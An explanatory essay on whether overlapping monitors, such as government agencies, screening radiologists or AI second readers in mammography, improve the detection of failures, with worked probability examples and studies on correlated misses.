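# Redundancy and Overlap Among Agencies as a Source of Reliable Detection

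## What do redundancy and overlap among agencies mean?

Governments often have more than one body watching for the same kind of failure. In the United States, certain hand-held infant carriers that parents can also use in cars are regulated by both the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which mainly oversees vehicles, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which mainly oversees household goods. Either agency could notice a badly made carrier. The example comes from *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for analysts by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Scholars of public administration, who study how governments organize their work, have long disagreed about whether such overlap is a safeguard or a waste of money. The question matters for any danger that a single body might overlook, from unsafe products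 to gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and state as AI systems replace human participation.

A monitor here is any body that watches for a given kind of failure and can report it, such as an agency, an auditor, a statistical office, or an outside evaluator. Redundancy means having more monitors on a task than anyone would need if none of them ever failed. It is duplication when the monitors do the same task in the same way, as when two inspectors from one office go through a factory with the same checklist. It is overlap when monitors with different main duties or methods watch for some of the same failures, as with the infant carriers.

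A monitor can miss a real failure, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a failure that has not occurred. A second monitor can catch some failures that the first one misses, though it also adds false alarms of its own. How many of those failures it catches depends on how independent the two monitors are. They are independent if a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. If both agencies judged a carrier by the same test report from its manufacturer, a mistake in the report would mislead both of them, and the second agency would add very little.

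### Landau's attack on the one-agency rule

Under the traditional doctrine, each task belongs to one agency with a clear line of command, and a second agency doing the same task is waste. There are decent reasons for this view. Taxpayers pay twice for duplicated work, nobody knows whom to blame when it goes badly, and uncoordinated programs can work against each other. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, by the law professor Michael Doran, still described this as the dominant position among academics in 2011, and cited Milton Friedman's proposal to replace the overlapping American anti-poverty programs with cash grants. Some defense secretaries have held the same view. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) quotes Donald Rumsfeld as saying that "a person performing a redundant task is not contributing to our defense," and notes that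 Robert McNamara, an earlier defense secretary, brought in a new planning and budgeting system partly to eliminate redundancy.

Martin Landau, a political scientist at the City University of New York, attacked the doctrine in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with an emergency landing he had been through. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, and the pilot told him afterwards that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. In Landau's view, the plane was reliable because "a commercial airliner is a very redundant system", and luck had little to do with the landing.

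Any part of an organization can fail. If each function has only one part, and each part depends on the one before it, a single failure stops the whole organization, so it is reliable only if every part is perfect. Nobody knows how to make even aircraft parts perfect, let alone officials. Engineers therefore make machines reliable by including parts that can take over from one another, and Landau saw no reason for people who design agencies to do otherwise.

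In an organization that had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", he wrote, "error could not be detected". A lone agency produces only one answer, so there is no other answer to compare it with. He therefore wanted several strategies to run independently at the same time. Putting a plan into effect is an experiment, he reasoned, and an experiment without controls cannot show which course is best. Managers who settle on one program too early may do so for economy and control, but the economy is false and the control is only ritual, because they are acting as if they knew what they do not know.

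Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, a blog post on defense procurement that reproduces these passages, applies them to the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon committed early to a single development program, which left it with no alternative for comparing results. Congress authorized two competing engines for the aircraft, as Doran notes, but in February 2011 the House voted to end funding for one of them, largely because of cost.

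The airliner example supports only the first half of Landau's case. A pilot soon notices a faulty rudder and uses something else instead, but an agency that has overlooked a danger looks exactly like one that has nothing to report. A backup agency that waited for the first one to fail would therefore be useless, because nobody would know when to call on it. The backup has to monitor all the time, and somebody has to compare its findings with the first agency's.

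Blanken and Lepore describe a case in which such a comparison helped. The US Navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile and talked to both of the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The Los Alamos representatives said it could not be done. Edward Teller, speaking for the rival laboratory at Livermore, promised it in five years, and a submarine tested the resulting missile in May 1962. Political leaders who could not judge the physics could see that one laboratory had delivered what the other had called impossible. The story is Teller's own recollection, and he was not a neutral witness, but it shows why a second body can be useful to someone who cannot check the work of the first.

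### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The mathematical idea behind Landau's argument comes from John von Neumann's 1956 paper *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Von Neumann imagined a computing machine in which every element has a small, fixed probability of giving a wrong output. In a long computation, the errors accumulate until the final answer is nearly worthless. If the machine instead runs the computation three times in parallel, another element can compare the results and pass on whatever at least two of them agree on, so that a single wrong result is outvoted.

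That is not quite enough, because the voting element sometimes fails too, and the machine can never be more reliable than its last voter. Von Neumann's fuller solution was to replace each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, take the signal carried by the great majority of them, and correct the stray ones after each step. If the elements err rarely enough and independently, the designer can make the whole machine as reliable as he likes by adding wires to the bundles, without improving any individual element.

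The appeal of this argument is easy to see for anyone who has worked with real agencies, but it depends on the parts failing independently, a condition that engineers can often meet and governments often cannot. Agencies may read each other's reports, hire from the same few universities, or relax because another agency is on duty, and so miss the same problems. The voting rule also doesn't transfer neatly, because von Neumann's machine discards the odd result, while a second monitor is useful because it may be the only one to see something. Landau argued by analogy and did not count the failures that overlapping agencies had actually caught, though Jonathan Bendor's study of transit agencies later tested the idea.

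### Redundancy and extra capacity

Two agencies can work in the same field without being redundant. Blanken and Lepore, writing about military planning, sort cases into four types by asking whether the agents are alike or approach the task differently, and whether the person in charge needs only the best result or uses all the results together.

| | Agents alike | Agents different |
|---|---|---|
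| **Only the best result counts** | True redundancy: parallel military communication lines, where one surviving line is enough | Mission overlap: bombers, submarine missiles and land-based missiles, each able to inflict massive damage on the Soviet Union |
| **All results add up** | Expanded capacity: the growth of US armored divisions from 5 to 16 in the Second World War | Portfolio diversification: German fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns, both defending cities from bombing |

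Detection of a given failure belongs in the top row, because one correct report is enough. True redundancy then corresponds to duplication among monitors, and mission overlap corresponds to overlap. Confusion arises in the bottom row. Suppose a government has one inspectorate for a thousand factories, creates a second, and gives each of them five hundred. It has expanded capacity and may well get better inspections, but every factory still has exactly one watcher, so a miss is as final as it was before. The number of agencies in a policy area is therefore a poor measure of redundancy. Doran reports that more than a dozen federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, but detection depends on how many of them could notice the same bad batch.

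How alike the units are also matters, because different units tend to fail at different times. Blanken and Lepore describe a hypothetical campaign against enemy tanks that lasts from winter into spring. In winter, bad weather grounds the aircraft while the anti-tank troops keep fighting. When the thaw leaves the troops stuck in mud, the aircraft can fly again. A commander with twice as many aircraft and no ground troops would have been helpless all winter. Variety requires more research and training, which a planner has to weigh against the chance that one cause will disable a whole class of units.

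None of this settles whether a particular case of redundancy is worth having. In the 1950s the US Air Force and the US Army each developed a medium-range ballistic missile, Thor and Jupiter, which one general called "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Blanken and Lepore attribute this apparent redundancy to the ordinary wish of a bureaucracy to grow, helped by its political masters knowing less about its work than it does. They also attribute waste to contractors and members of Congress with jobs to protect. A former commandant of the Marine Corps, for example, recalled that it took him four years to get rid of a single anti-aircraft missile he did not want.

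### Where the overlap comes from

Most overlap among American agencies was probably not designed to improve reliability. Doran traces much of it to the committees of Congress. Each standing committee has its own subject matter, but the boundaries between them are vague and overlap. Members want to win reelection, gain prestige and make good policy, and all three aims usually lead them to use their committee's jurisdiction and try to expand it. The simplest way to do that is to create a program or an agency, which the committee can then oversee. Those aims give members no reason to coordinate with what other committees have created. Committees can also block floor amendments and dominate the conferences that reconcile House and Senate bills, so a majority that wants to reduce the overlap has trouble doing so.

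In one of Doran's examples, the House committee on natural resources could set up an agency in the Department of the Interior to oversee drilling in coastal waters. The energy committee could set up a parallel agency in the Department of Energy, and the transportation committee could set up a third in the Department of Transportation. Three agencies would then monitor the same risk, in Doran's words "by accident rather than by design". Committees also keep close control over agencies once they exist. Doran cites a 1994 count in which ninety committees and subcommittees claimed jurisdiction over the Environmental Protection Agency.

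Doran assumes, rather than proves, that Congress ordinarily does not choose redundancy for its own sake, and he allows for exceptions and for other causes. The assumption is plausible, and it weakens the inference that overlapping programs will fail independently. Legal scholars who defend redundancy have argued that the failure of food stamps should be independent of the failure of the earned income tax credit, since both get money or food to poor households. That may be true, but if nobody chose the pair for that reason, someone has to check whether it is. Overlap that grew out of turf battles may bring in monitors with usefully different methods, or it may just as easily produce two offices that work from the same data.

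### The auditors' case against overlap

Since 2010 the law has required GAO to report every year on federal programs with duplicative goals or activities. GAO defines its terms differently from the usage above. Duplication means that two or more agencies do the same things or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries. Overlap means that their goals, activities or target groups are similar. Fragmentation means that more than one agency works in the same broad area "and opportunities exist to improve service delivery", so the term itself comes close to a criticism. None of the three definitions depends on whether one agency catches what another misses.

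GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts the financial benefits of this work since 2011 at about $774.3 billion, which GAO calls a rough estimate, and estimates that $100 billion or more could still be gained. The total doesn't measure the cost of overlap, because the series also covers other savings and extra revenue. Of the 38 new topics this year, 17 concern duplication, overlap or fragmentation. The largest saving among the listed examples, about $169.8 billion, came from tighter spending limits on state experiments with Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and did not involve two agencies doing the same job. One example that did is the $3.8 billion that GAO credits to a 2022 agreement under which the Missile Defense Agency left the development of operational satellite constellations to the Space Development Agency.

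The report's complaints about oversight concern poor coordination more than the number of agencies. Thirteen agencies run overlapping efforts against consumer scams without a national strategy, and they do not work together on data about how common scams are. GAO wants the FBI to lead a joint strategy and the agencies to produce a single estimate of how many people scams affect. It also warns that the risk of fraud is higher where federal efforts overlap or fragment. Landau's argument partly supports GAO, because agencies that never compare their figures do not provide the check he was after. But a single agreed figure would leave nothing to compare it with, so two or three separate estimates based on a common definition seem a better remedy.

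GAO sees some benefit in having several agencies involved. The 2026 report says this may be "appropriate or beneficial" because some federal tasks are very complex or very large, which is mostly a point about capacity. The 2015 guide goes further and tells analysts to list the positive effects of overlap as well as the negative ones. GAO found that having several food assistance programs made a household more likely to hear about the right one, but it identified no gain in cost-effectiveness. It also accepted that agencies with different expertise can oversee consumer products more comprehensively, using infant carriers as its example, but the agencies' own reports are weak evidence for this. The same review found recreational boating equipment that might have fallen under either the Coast Guard or the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The two agencies dealt with each other informally and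 infrequently, and GAO warned that without a clearer division of duties some unsafe products might go unregulated.

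## How much does a second independent monitor add?

Probability theory gives the amount a second monitor adds when the two monitors are independent. A real second monitor usually adds less, but this ideal case is a useful benchmark.

### Multiplying the misses

Suppose a monitor reports a real failure with probability p, and so misses it with probability 1 − p. If n monitors are independent, the chance that they all miss it is the product of their separate chances, (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them reports it is whatever remains:

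1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each monitor detects a failure with probability p = 0.8, one monitor misses 20 failures in every 100. A second, independent monitor does as well on those 20 as on any others, so it catches 16 of them and only 4 get past both. The chance of detection rises from 0.8 to 0.96. A third monitor raises it to 0.992 and a fourth to 0.9984. Each added monitor catches 80 percent of the failures that the earlier ones miss, so each adds less than the one before.

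If two independent monitors each catch a share p of failures, the second adds p(1 − p) to the share caught, which is largest when p is 0.5. Two monitors that each catch half of all failures together catch three quarters, a gain of 25 percentage points. If each catches 95 percent, the second adds 4.75 points. That might still be worth paying for if the failures are catastrophic, since the share that goes undetected falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent.

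Engineers use this multiplication to vouch for the reliability of machines they could never test for long enough. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of a part that fails with probability 0.0001 over some period. Two independent parts both fail with probability 0.00000001, so the engineer can show a ten-thousandfold improvement by calculation alone. The US aviation regulator allows each safety-critical element of an airliner no more than one failure in a billion hours, and redundancy makes such a figure believable. Downer objects that the calculation takes independence for granted. It is even harder to apply to agencies, because nobody knows p for even one of them.

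Adding monitors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of n independent monitors wrongly reports a failure in a sound case with probability q, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.05, that is 0.0975 for two monitors and about 0.143 for three. These are nearly two and three times the chance with one monitor, whereas the probability of detection soon levels off because it can't go above 1.

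### Any one, both, or two of three

How much the false alarms matter depends on how rare real failures are. Suppose the monitors examine 1,000 cases, of which 10 are real failures and 990 are sound. The table gives the average result under different alarm rules, which set how many monitors must raise an alarm before it counts.

| Alarm rule | Chance of catching a real failure | Chance of a false alarm in a sound case | Failures caught, out of 10 | False alarms, in 990 sound cases | Share of alarms that are true |
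|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 0.8 | 0.05 | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Any one of two | 0.96 | 0.0975 | 9.6 | 96.5 | 9% |
| Both of two | 0.64 | 0.0025 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Two of three | 0.896 | 0.00725 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 56% |

Under the any-one rule, two monitors catch 1.6 more failures than one and raise 47 more false alarms, or about 29 for each extra failure caught. That is worthwhile if the failure is a collapsing dam and a false alarm takes up an engineer's afternoon, but not if every false alarm closes a factory for a month. Requiring both monitors to agree nearly eliminates the false alarms, but the pair then catches fewer failures than either monitor would alone, even though the government pays more for two agencies than for one.

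Requiring at least two of three monitors to agree catches more failures than a lone monitor and raises fewer false alarms, but it takes two more monitors. If each monitor catches 80 percent of failures, the chance that exactly two catch a given failure is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, and the chance that all three do is 0.512, which makes 0.896 in total. This is von Neumann's majority vote again, and it improves detection only if each monitor catches more than half of the failures. With p = 0.4, a majority of three catches just 35 percent of them, fewer than one monitor would, because the vote discards any alarm that only one monitor raises.

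However, a government can investigate after any single alarm and act only if the investigation confirms it. In the example, this would mean investigating about 106 of the 1,000 cases in depth. The scheme keeps most of the extra detection as long as the investigators are good at recognizing true alarms.

### Vetoes and the Challenger launch

Landau was mainly concerned with organizations that stop working when a part fails. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, built on Landau's work to develop a theory of reliability that covers both kinds of mistake in a yes-or-no decision (type I and type II errors). He used it to study NASA's administrative behavior before and after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, and to ask how far the agency's organization was to blame.

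NASA can launch an unsafe shuttle or hold back a safe one. Which mistake is more likely depends on how it arranges the units that approve launches. In a serial arrangement, every unit must approve, so any one can stop the launch. In a parallel arrangement, one unit's approval is enough. Suppose there are two independent units, and each objects to an unsafe shuttle with probability 0.8 and to a safe one with probability 0.05. In series, an unsafe shuttle flies only if both units miss the fault, which has probability 0.04, but they hold back a safe shuttle with probability 0.0975. In parallel, they hold back a safe shuttle with probability only 0.0025, but an unsafe one flies with probability 0.36.

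Here "serial" and "parallel" describe approvals to act, which is confusing when thinking about alarms because "parallel" suggests two watchers, either of whom can raise the alarm. A serial chain, in which any unit can veto the launch, corresponds to an any-one rule for alarms. A parallel arrangement corresponds to an all rule, because every unit must object to stop the launch.

This exposes a limit in Landau's airliner example. The airliner is a parallel system, which keeps flying as long as one part can do the job. An agency that copied that design for its launch decisions would become very reliable at launching, which is good only if the shuttle is safe to launch. An agency with a schedule to keep might well drift in that direction, because everyone notices a delay, while an unsafe launch that happens to go well looks like a success.

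On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials disputed the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. The presidential commission on the accident reported that the people who gave the final approval had not known about the objection. The engineers' objection could stop the launch only if they persuaded others to back it, so the process was more like an all rule, under which every monitor must object, than the chain of vetoes it appeared to be.

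NASA then set up a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency. But it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that organizational barriers still blocked critical safety information and "stifled professional differences of opinion". The board also described an informal chain of command that operated outside the agency's rules. Giving someone an extra veto on paper is therefore weak evidence that they can use it.

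### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast screening is one of the few fields where researchers have measured what a second monitor adds. In England, two readers examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and each decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, arbitrators decide. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2018) analyzed a year of records from 33 English centers, covering 805,206 women.

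| Whose decision counts | Women recalled | Share of women screened |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Either reader | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Both readers, with arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

Screening detected 7,055 cancers, and the second reader alone spotted 627 of them, or 8.9 percent. To find these, the second readers flagged 11,562 women whom the first readers had passed, about 18 women for each extra cancer. The first readers flagged about 6 women for each cancer. A second monitor's extra alarms are normally less often true than the first monitor's, because the first monitor has already caught the easy cases. In the example with p = 0.8, 14 percent of a lone monitor's alarms are true, compared with only about 3 percent of the alarms that a second monitor adds.

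With arbitration, the centers recalled 5,432 fewer women than the first readers would have recalled alone, and they still found the cancers that only the second readers had noticed. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the 7,055 cancers exclude any that a first reader flagged and the arbitrators dismissed. The net gain over a single reader must therefore be somewhat below 627. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers 401,682 women in England, shows the same pattern in recalls. The first readers recalled 9.57 percent of women at their first screening and the second readers 8.86 percent, but after arbitration the figure was 7.52 percent.

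The extra cancers were also less serious on average. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that 30.5 percent of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22 percent of the other cancers. The invasive ones were also smaller, at 14.2 millimeters across compared with 16.7. This may mean that the second reader catches cancers earlier, when treatment is easier. It may also mean that some women are treated for cancers that would never have harmed them, a concern other researchers raise in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The article also notes that only 12 of the centers hid the first reader's decision from the second. In the rest, the second reader could see that decision before making their own, so the study did not measure what an independent reader would add.

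### When software replaces the second reader

A second radiologist is expensive, and Britain is short of radiologists, so screening programs have been trying out AI as the second reader. Two radiologists with the same training read scans in nearly the same way. Software works differently, so it may catch cancers that both of them would miss.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial tested replacing one of two radiologists with AI. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that, among 58,344 women, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. The ratio was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.09, which is good evidence that the replacement did not reduce detection but weak evidence of an improvement.

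MASAI, a larger Swedish trial, used AI to score mammograms for risk, sending lower-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the AI arm was not appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8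 percent without it, and in both groups it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without breast cancer.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that MASAI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and that AI support cut reading work by 44 percent. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the recall rate was 2.2 percent in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. MASAI therefore detected more cancers with fewer second readings, which were concentrated on the riskier images. Because the AI group also had marks on the images, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from concentrating the second readings. The researchers told The Straits Times (*AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*) that they had used one AI system, one type of mammography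 machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and that the results did not support replacing clinicians.

A British study is more useful for understanding alarm rules because it separates the alarms from what people did with them. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old mammograms from two London centers and replaced the second reader's decision with that of an AI system made by Google, where several of the researchers work. Pairs of readers then arbitrated under each center's normal rules. The analysis covered 45,602 women and counted any cancer found within 39 months. The detection rates look low because this count includes cancers that no reader had recalled.

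| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that at least one reader flagged | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women whom neither reader flagged | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Healthy women cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Under an any-one rule, adding AI as the second reader raised detection by almost ten percentage points. After arbitration, the gain was only about one point. The arbitrators dismissed most of the false alarms, as intended, but they also overruled the software in 93 cases where the woman had cancer. In 80 of those, the cancer was found only later, between screenings or at the next round.

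The radiologists had good reason to dismiss some of the software's alarms. Warren and colleagues could check the exact location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of them the software had marked healthy tissue instead. But in 24 cases the software had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still sent the woman home. Human arbitrators are least able to confirm the cancers that only the software can detect. Much of what an unusual monitor adds can be lost this way if the people who check its alarms miss the same things as everybody else.

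Simulations can miss this problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of the Google system on 115,973 mammograms and estimated that it would raise detection by 17.7 percent as a replacement second reader. Warren and colleagues, who had real people arbitrate, found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected. The samples differ, so arbitration may not explain the whole gap. Warren and colleagues also found that the software halved the number of human readings, and they estimated that total reading time would fall by about 40 percent even though arbitrations rose by 53 percent.

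On average, AI support has matched double reading. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies from 2017 to 2024, with 1.03 million screens, and found a detection ratio of 1.01 and a recall ratio of 1.00. Some individual studies, including MASAI and Korea's AI-STREAM, found clearly more cancers with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection in AI-STREAM was 13.8 percent higher, although the comparison was with one radiologist, not two. A much larger British trial, EDITH, has begun recruiting. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and aims to test whether most images need only one specialist instead of two.

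### Estimating what everyone missed

Researchers can work out how many cancers a reader missed because most of them are eventually discovered, but many other failures never are. If a single monitor reports 40 failures, its list gives no indication of how many more there were. A second monitor's list can provide some indication if the two lists can be compared failure by failure.

Say monitor A finds 40 failures and monitor B finds 30, and 24 of them appear on both lists. B therefore found 24 of A's 40, or 60 percent. If B is independent of A, those 40 are a fair sample of all failures as far as B is concerned, so B should have found about 60 percent of the total. B found 30, and 30 is 60 percent of 50. In one step:

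40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the monitors found 46 different failures (40 + 30 − 24) out of an estimated 50, so about 4 escaped both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. The comparison also gives an estimate of p for each monitor, 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B.

With lists this short, chance alone gives the estimated total of 50 a standard error of nearly 3, so the number missed by both agencies could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nine or ten. False alarms on either list and clerical errors also distort the estimate. If an analyst fails to recognize 4 of the shared failures because the agencies spell a company's name differently, the estimated total rises from 50 to 60, and the number missed by both rises from 4 to 10. The agencies also have to keep separate records of individual cases,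 because an analyst can't tell from totals alone which cases appear on both lists.

Shared blind spots distort the estimate most. If there were really 70 failures, and 20 were invisible to both monitors because both relied on documents from the company they were checking, the lists would still contain 40 and 30 failures, with 24 on both, and the estimate would still be 50. Both monitors would have missed 24 failures, not the estimated 4. The estimate is also too low, though less severely, whenever the failures one monitor misses are harder for the other to spot. The lists then overlap more than independent lists would, and dividing by the larger overlap gives a smaller total. If the monitors have instead split the territory between them, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

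The English mammograms show how large the error can be. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues do not report how many cancers only the first reader found, but the two readers recall women at similar rates, so suppose it was also 627. Each reader then found 6,428 cancers, both found 5,801, and the formula gives a total of about 7,123. That would mean both readers missed only 68 cancers, about 1 percent. In MASAI, ordinary double reading missed about 26 percent. The comparison is imperfect, because MASAI took place in Sweden and some of those tumors must have grown after the screening. But the software in the London study flagged nearly a third of the interval cancers on the original images, though not always in the right spot, so at least some of them were visible at screening. Two people trained to look for the same signs will agree on most of what they find, so their agreement is poor evidence that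 they have found everything.

### Checking the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau has used the two-list method since 1980 to check the national census, according to its *Post-Enumeration Surveys*. Here, a miss is a person left off the census. The Bureau separately surveys a sample of the population and matches each person it finds against the census. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* describes three resulting groups: people in the census only, people in the survey only, and people in both. If the census had counted 95 of every 100 people in the survey, the Bureau would infer that the census had counted about 95 percent of everyone.

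The Bureau also has to look for the census equivalent of false alarms, such as people counted twice. It reports the net error, which offsets these against the people left off. The net error for 2020 was −0.24 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, according to *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census*, from the Population Reference Bureau, a research organization. The census could still have missed many people. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) warns that a census can get close to the right total while treating groups and places very differently, and could then be less fair than one that missed 1 or 2 percent of people everywhere. The survey did find such differences. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) reports no significant error in the other 36 states or the District of Columbia. The survey also put the undercount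 of men aged 30 to 49 at 3.05 percent.

People who avoid the census may well avoid the survey too, and the survey can't detect those who do. The Bureau therefore has another check, demographic analysis, which doesn't depend on a second round of interviews. Analysts estimate the population from birth and death records, data on international migration, and enrollment in Medicare, the health program for older people (U.S. Census Bureau, 2022). For the whole country, demographic analysis gave a net error of −0.35 percent, close to the survey's result.

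The survey gave an undercount of 2.79 percent for children under five, while demographic analysis gave 5.4 percent. A likely reason for the gap is that a household that leaves a baby off the census form, perhaps because the child lives with a grandparent or splits time between two homes, leaves the baby out again when a survey interviewer asks. The birth records used in demographic analysis still include the child. So the survey's two-list estimate was probably too low for these children, and the Bureau could see this only because it had a source that did not depend on what households reported.

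Demographic analysis also has weaknesses, such as relying on migration figures that are hard to get right for young adults. It covers the whole population, while the survey leaves out people in institutions and other group quarters. For men aged 18 to 29, the survey found an undercount of 2.25 percent and demographic analysis found practically none. Birth records are a good reason to believe the higher figure for small children, but there is no comparable reason to prefer demographic analysis for young men.

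## What if the monitors miss the same things?

The 2020 census and the survey that checked it probably missed some of the same small children. A second count like this still helps, but it catches fewer of the first count's misses than an independent count would. With two monitors, how much of the independent count's benefit remains depends only on the correlation between their misses.

### Two monitors with correlated misses

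Suppose each monitor misses a real failure with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is r. If r is 0, the monitors are independent. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same failures. The chance that both miss a given failure is

m² + r m(1 − m)

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent monitors, and the second is the increase from their tendency to miss the same things. With m = 0.2, both monitors miss 4 failures in 100 when r = 0, and nearly 9 in 100 when r = 0.3 (0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.088). A correlation of 0.3 therefore more than doubles the number of failures that nobody reports. Of the 20 failures in 100 that the first monitor misses, the second catches about 11 instead of 16.

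A less accurate second monitor can therefore be the better choice. If the first monitor misses 20 percent of failures and the second independently misses 40 percent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 percent. That is slightly better than adding a monitor that misses only 20 percent but whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with those of the first.

How often three or more monitors all miss a failure depends on why their misses coincide. One event may stop all of them from detecting a failure, or some failures may be hard for anyone to spot. The correlation between each pair of monitors is therefore not enough to work out how often they all miss.

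### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have studied the first possibility for decades, because a reactor's backup pumps and generators are useless if one flood or one bad repair disables them all. They call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model. According to *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the software company PTC, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

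If each monitor misses a share m of failures, and a share b of those misses comes from a cause that affects every monitor while the rest are independent, the chance that all the monitors miss a failure is at least b × m, however many the government adds. For example, if each monitor misses 20 percent of failures and a tenth of those misses have a common cause, they will all miss at least 2 failures in every 100 on average. The government can lower that minimum by reducing b, for instance by adding a monitor that the common cause doesn't affect.

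Engineers can estimate figures like b from records of equipment failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from Idaho National Laboratory, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the University of California, describes the current American method. Engineers count how often exactly two, exactly three, or more components in a group fail from the same cause. For one type of motor-driven pump failure, about 1.1 percent of failures disabled two pumps together. The figure was 3.5 percent for failures with environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures, 1.9 percent for human error and 1.5 percent for design faults.

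Nobody keeps such a database for government agencies, so any value of b for them is a guess. The all-or-nothing assumption can also be too pessimistic, since something that causes two agencies to miss a problem may not affect a third. The NRC warns that uncertainties in its own modeling can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

### Failures that are hard for everyone

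Monitors can also miss the same failures without any shared accident. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyzes this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. The usual calculations assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed that, for programs drawn at random from the same population of programmers, this holds only if every input is equally difficult.

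They gave an example with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25 percent of tosses. The actual figure is 26 percent (half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36) because both coins respond to the same conditions, even though neither influences the other.

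In the same way, some failures are harder to notice than others. If a government picks two monitors separately from the same population, the chance that both miss a failure is

(average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate from one failure to another

The variance measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread. It can't be negative, so on average such monitors miss the same failures at least as often as independence predicts, and a low average miss rate doesn't make them independent.

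Suppose that 80 of 100 failures are easy to detect and each monitor misses 10 percent of them, while the other 20 are hard and each monitor misses 60 percent. Each monitor then misses 8 easy failures and 12 hard ones, or 20 in total. On average, two monitors both miss 0.8 easy failures and 7.2 hard ones, or 8 in total. That is twice the 4 expected if their misses were independent, and nearly all of the 8 are hard. The table compares this case with independent monitors and with the beta-factor example.

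| Number of monitors | Failures in 100 that all miss, if independent | If a tenth of misses have a common cause | If 20 failures are hard and 80 easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

In the last column, adding monitors keeps helping, though slowly, because each one has some chance of spotting a hard failure. This assumes that a single alarm is enough. Under majority rule, three monitors would miss about 15 of the 100 failures and five would miss about 14, but adding more after that would increase the number missed. Most monitors miss any given hard failure, so in a very large panel the majority would outvote the few that noticed it. The panel would miss all 20 hard failures, as many failures as one monitor misses alone. Eckhardt and Lee found this pattern in some of their examples.

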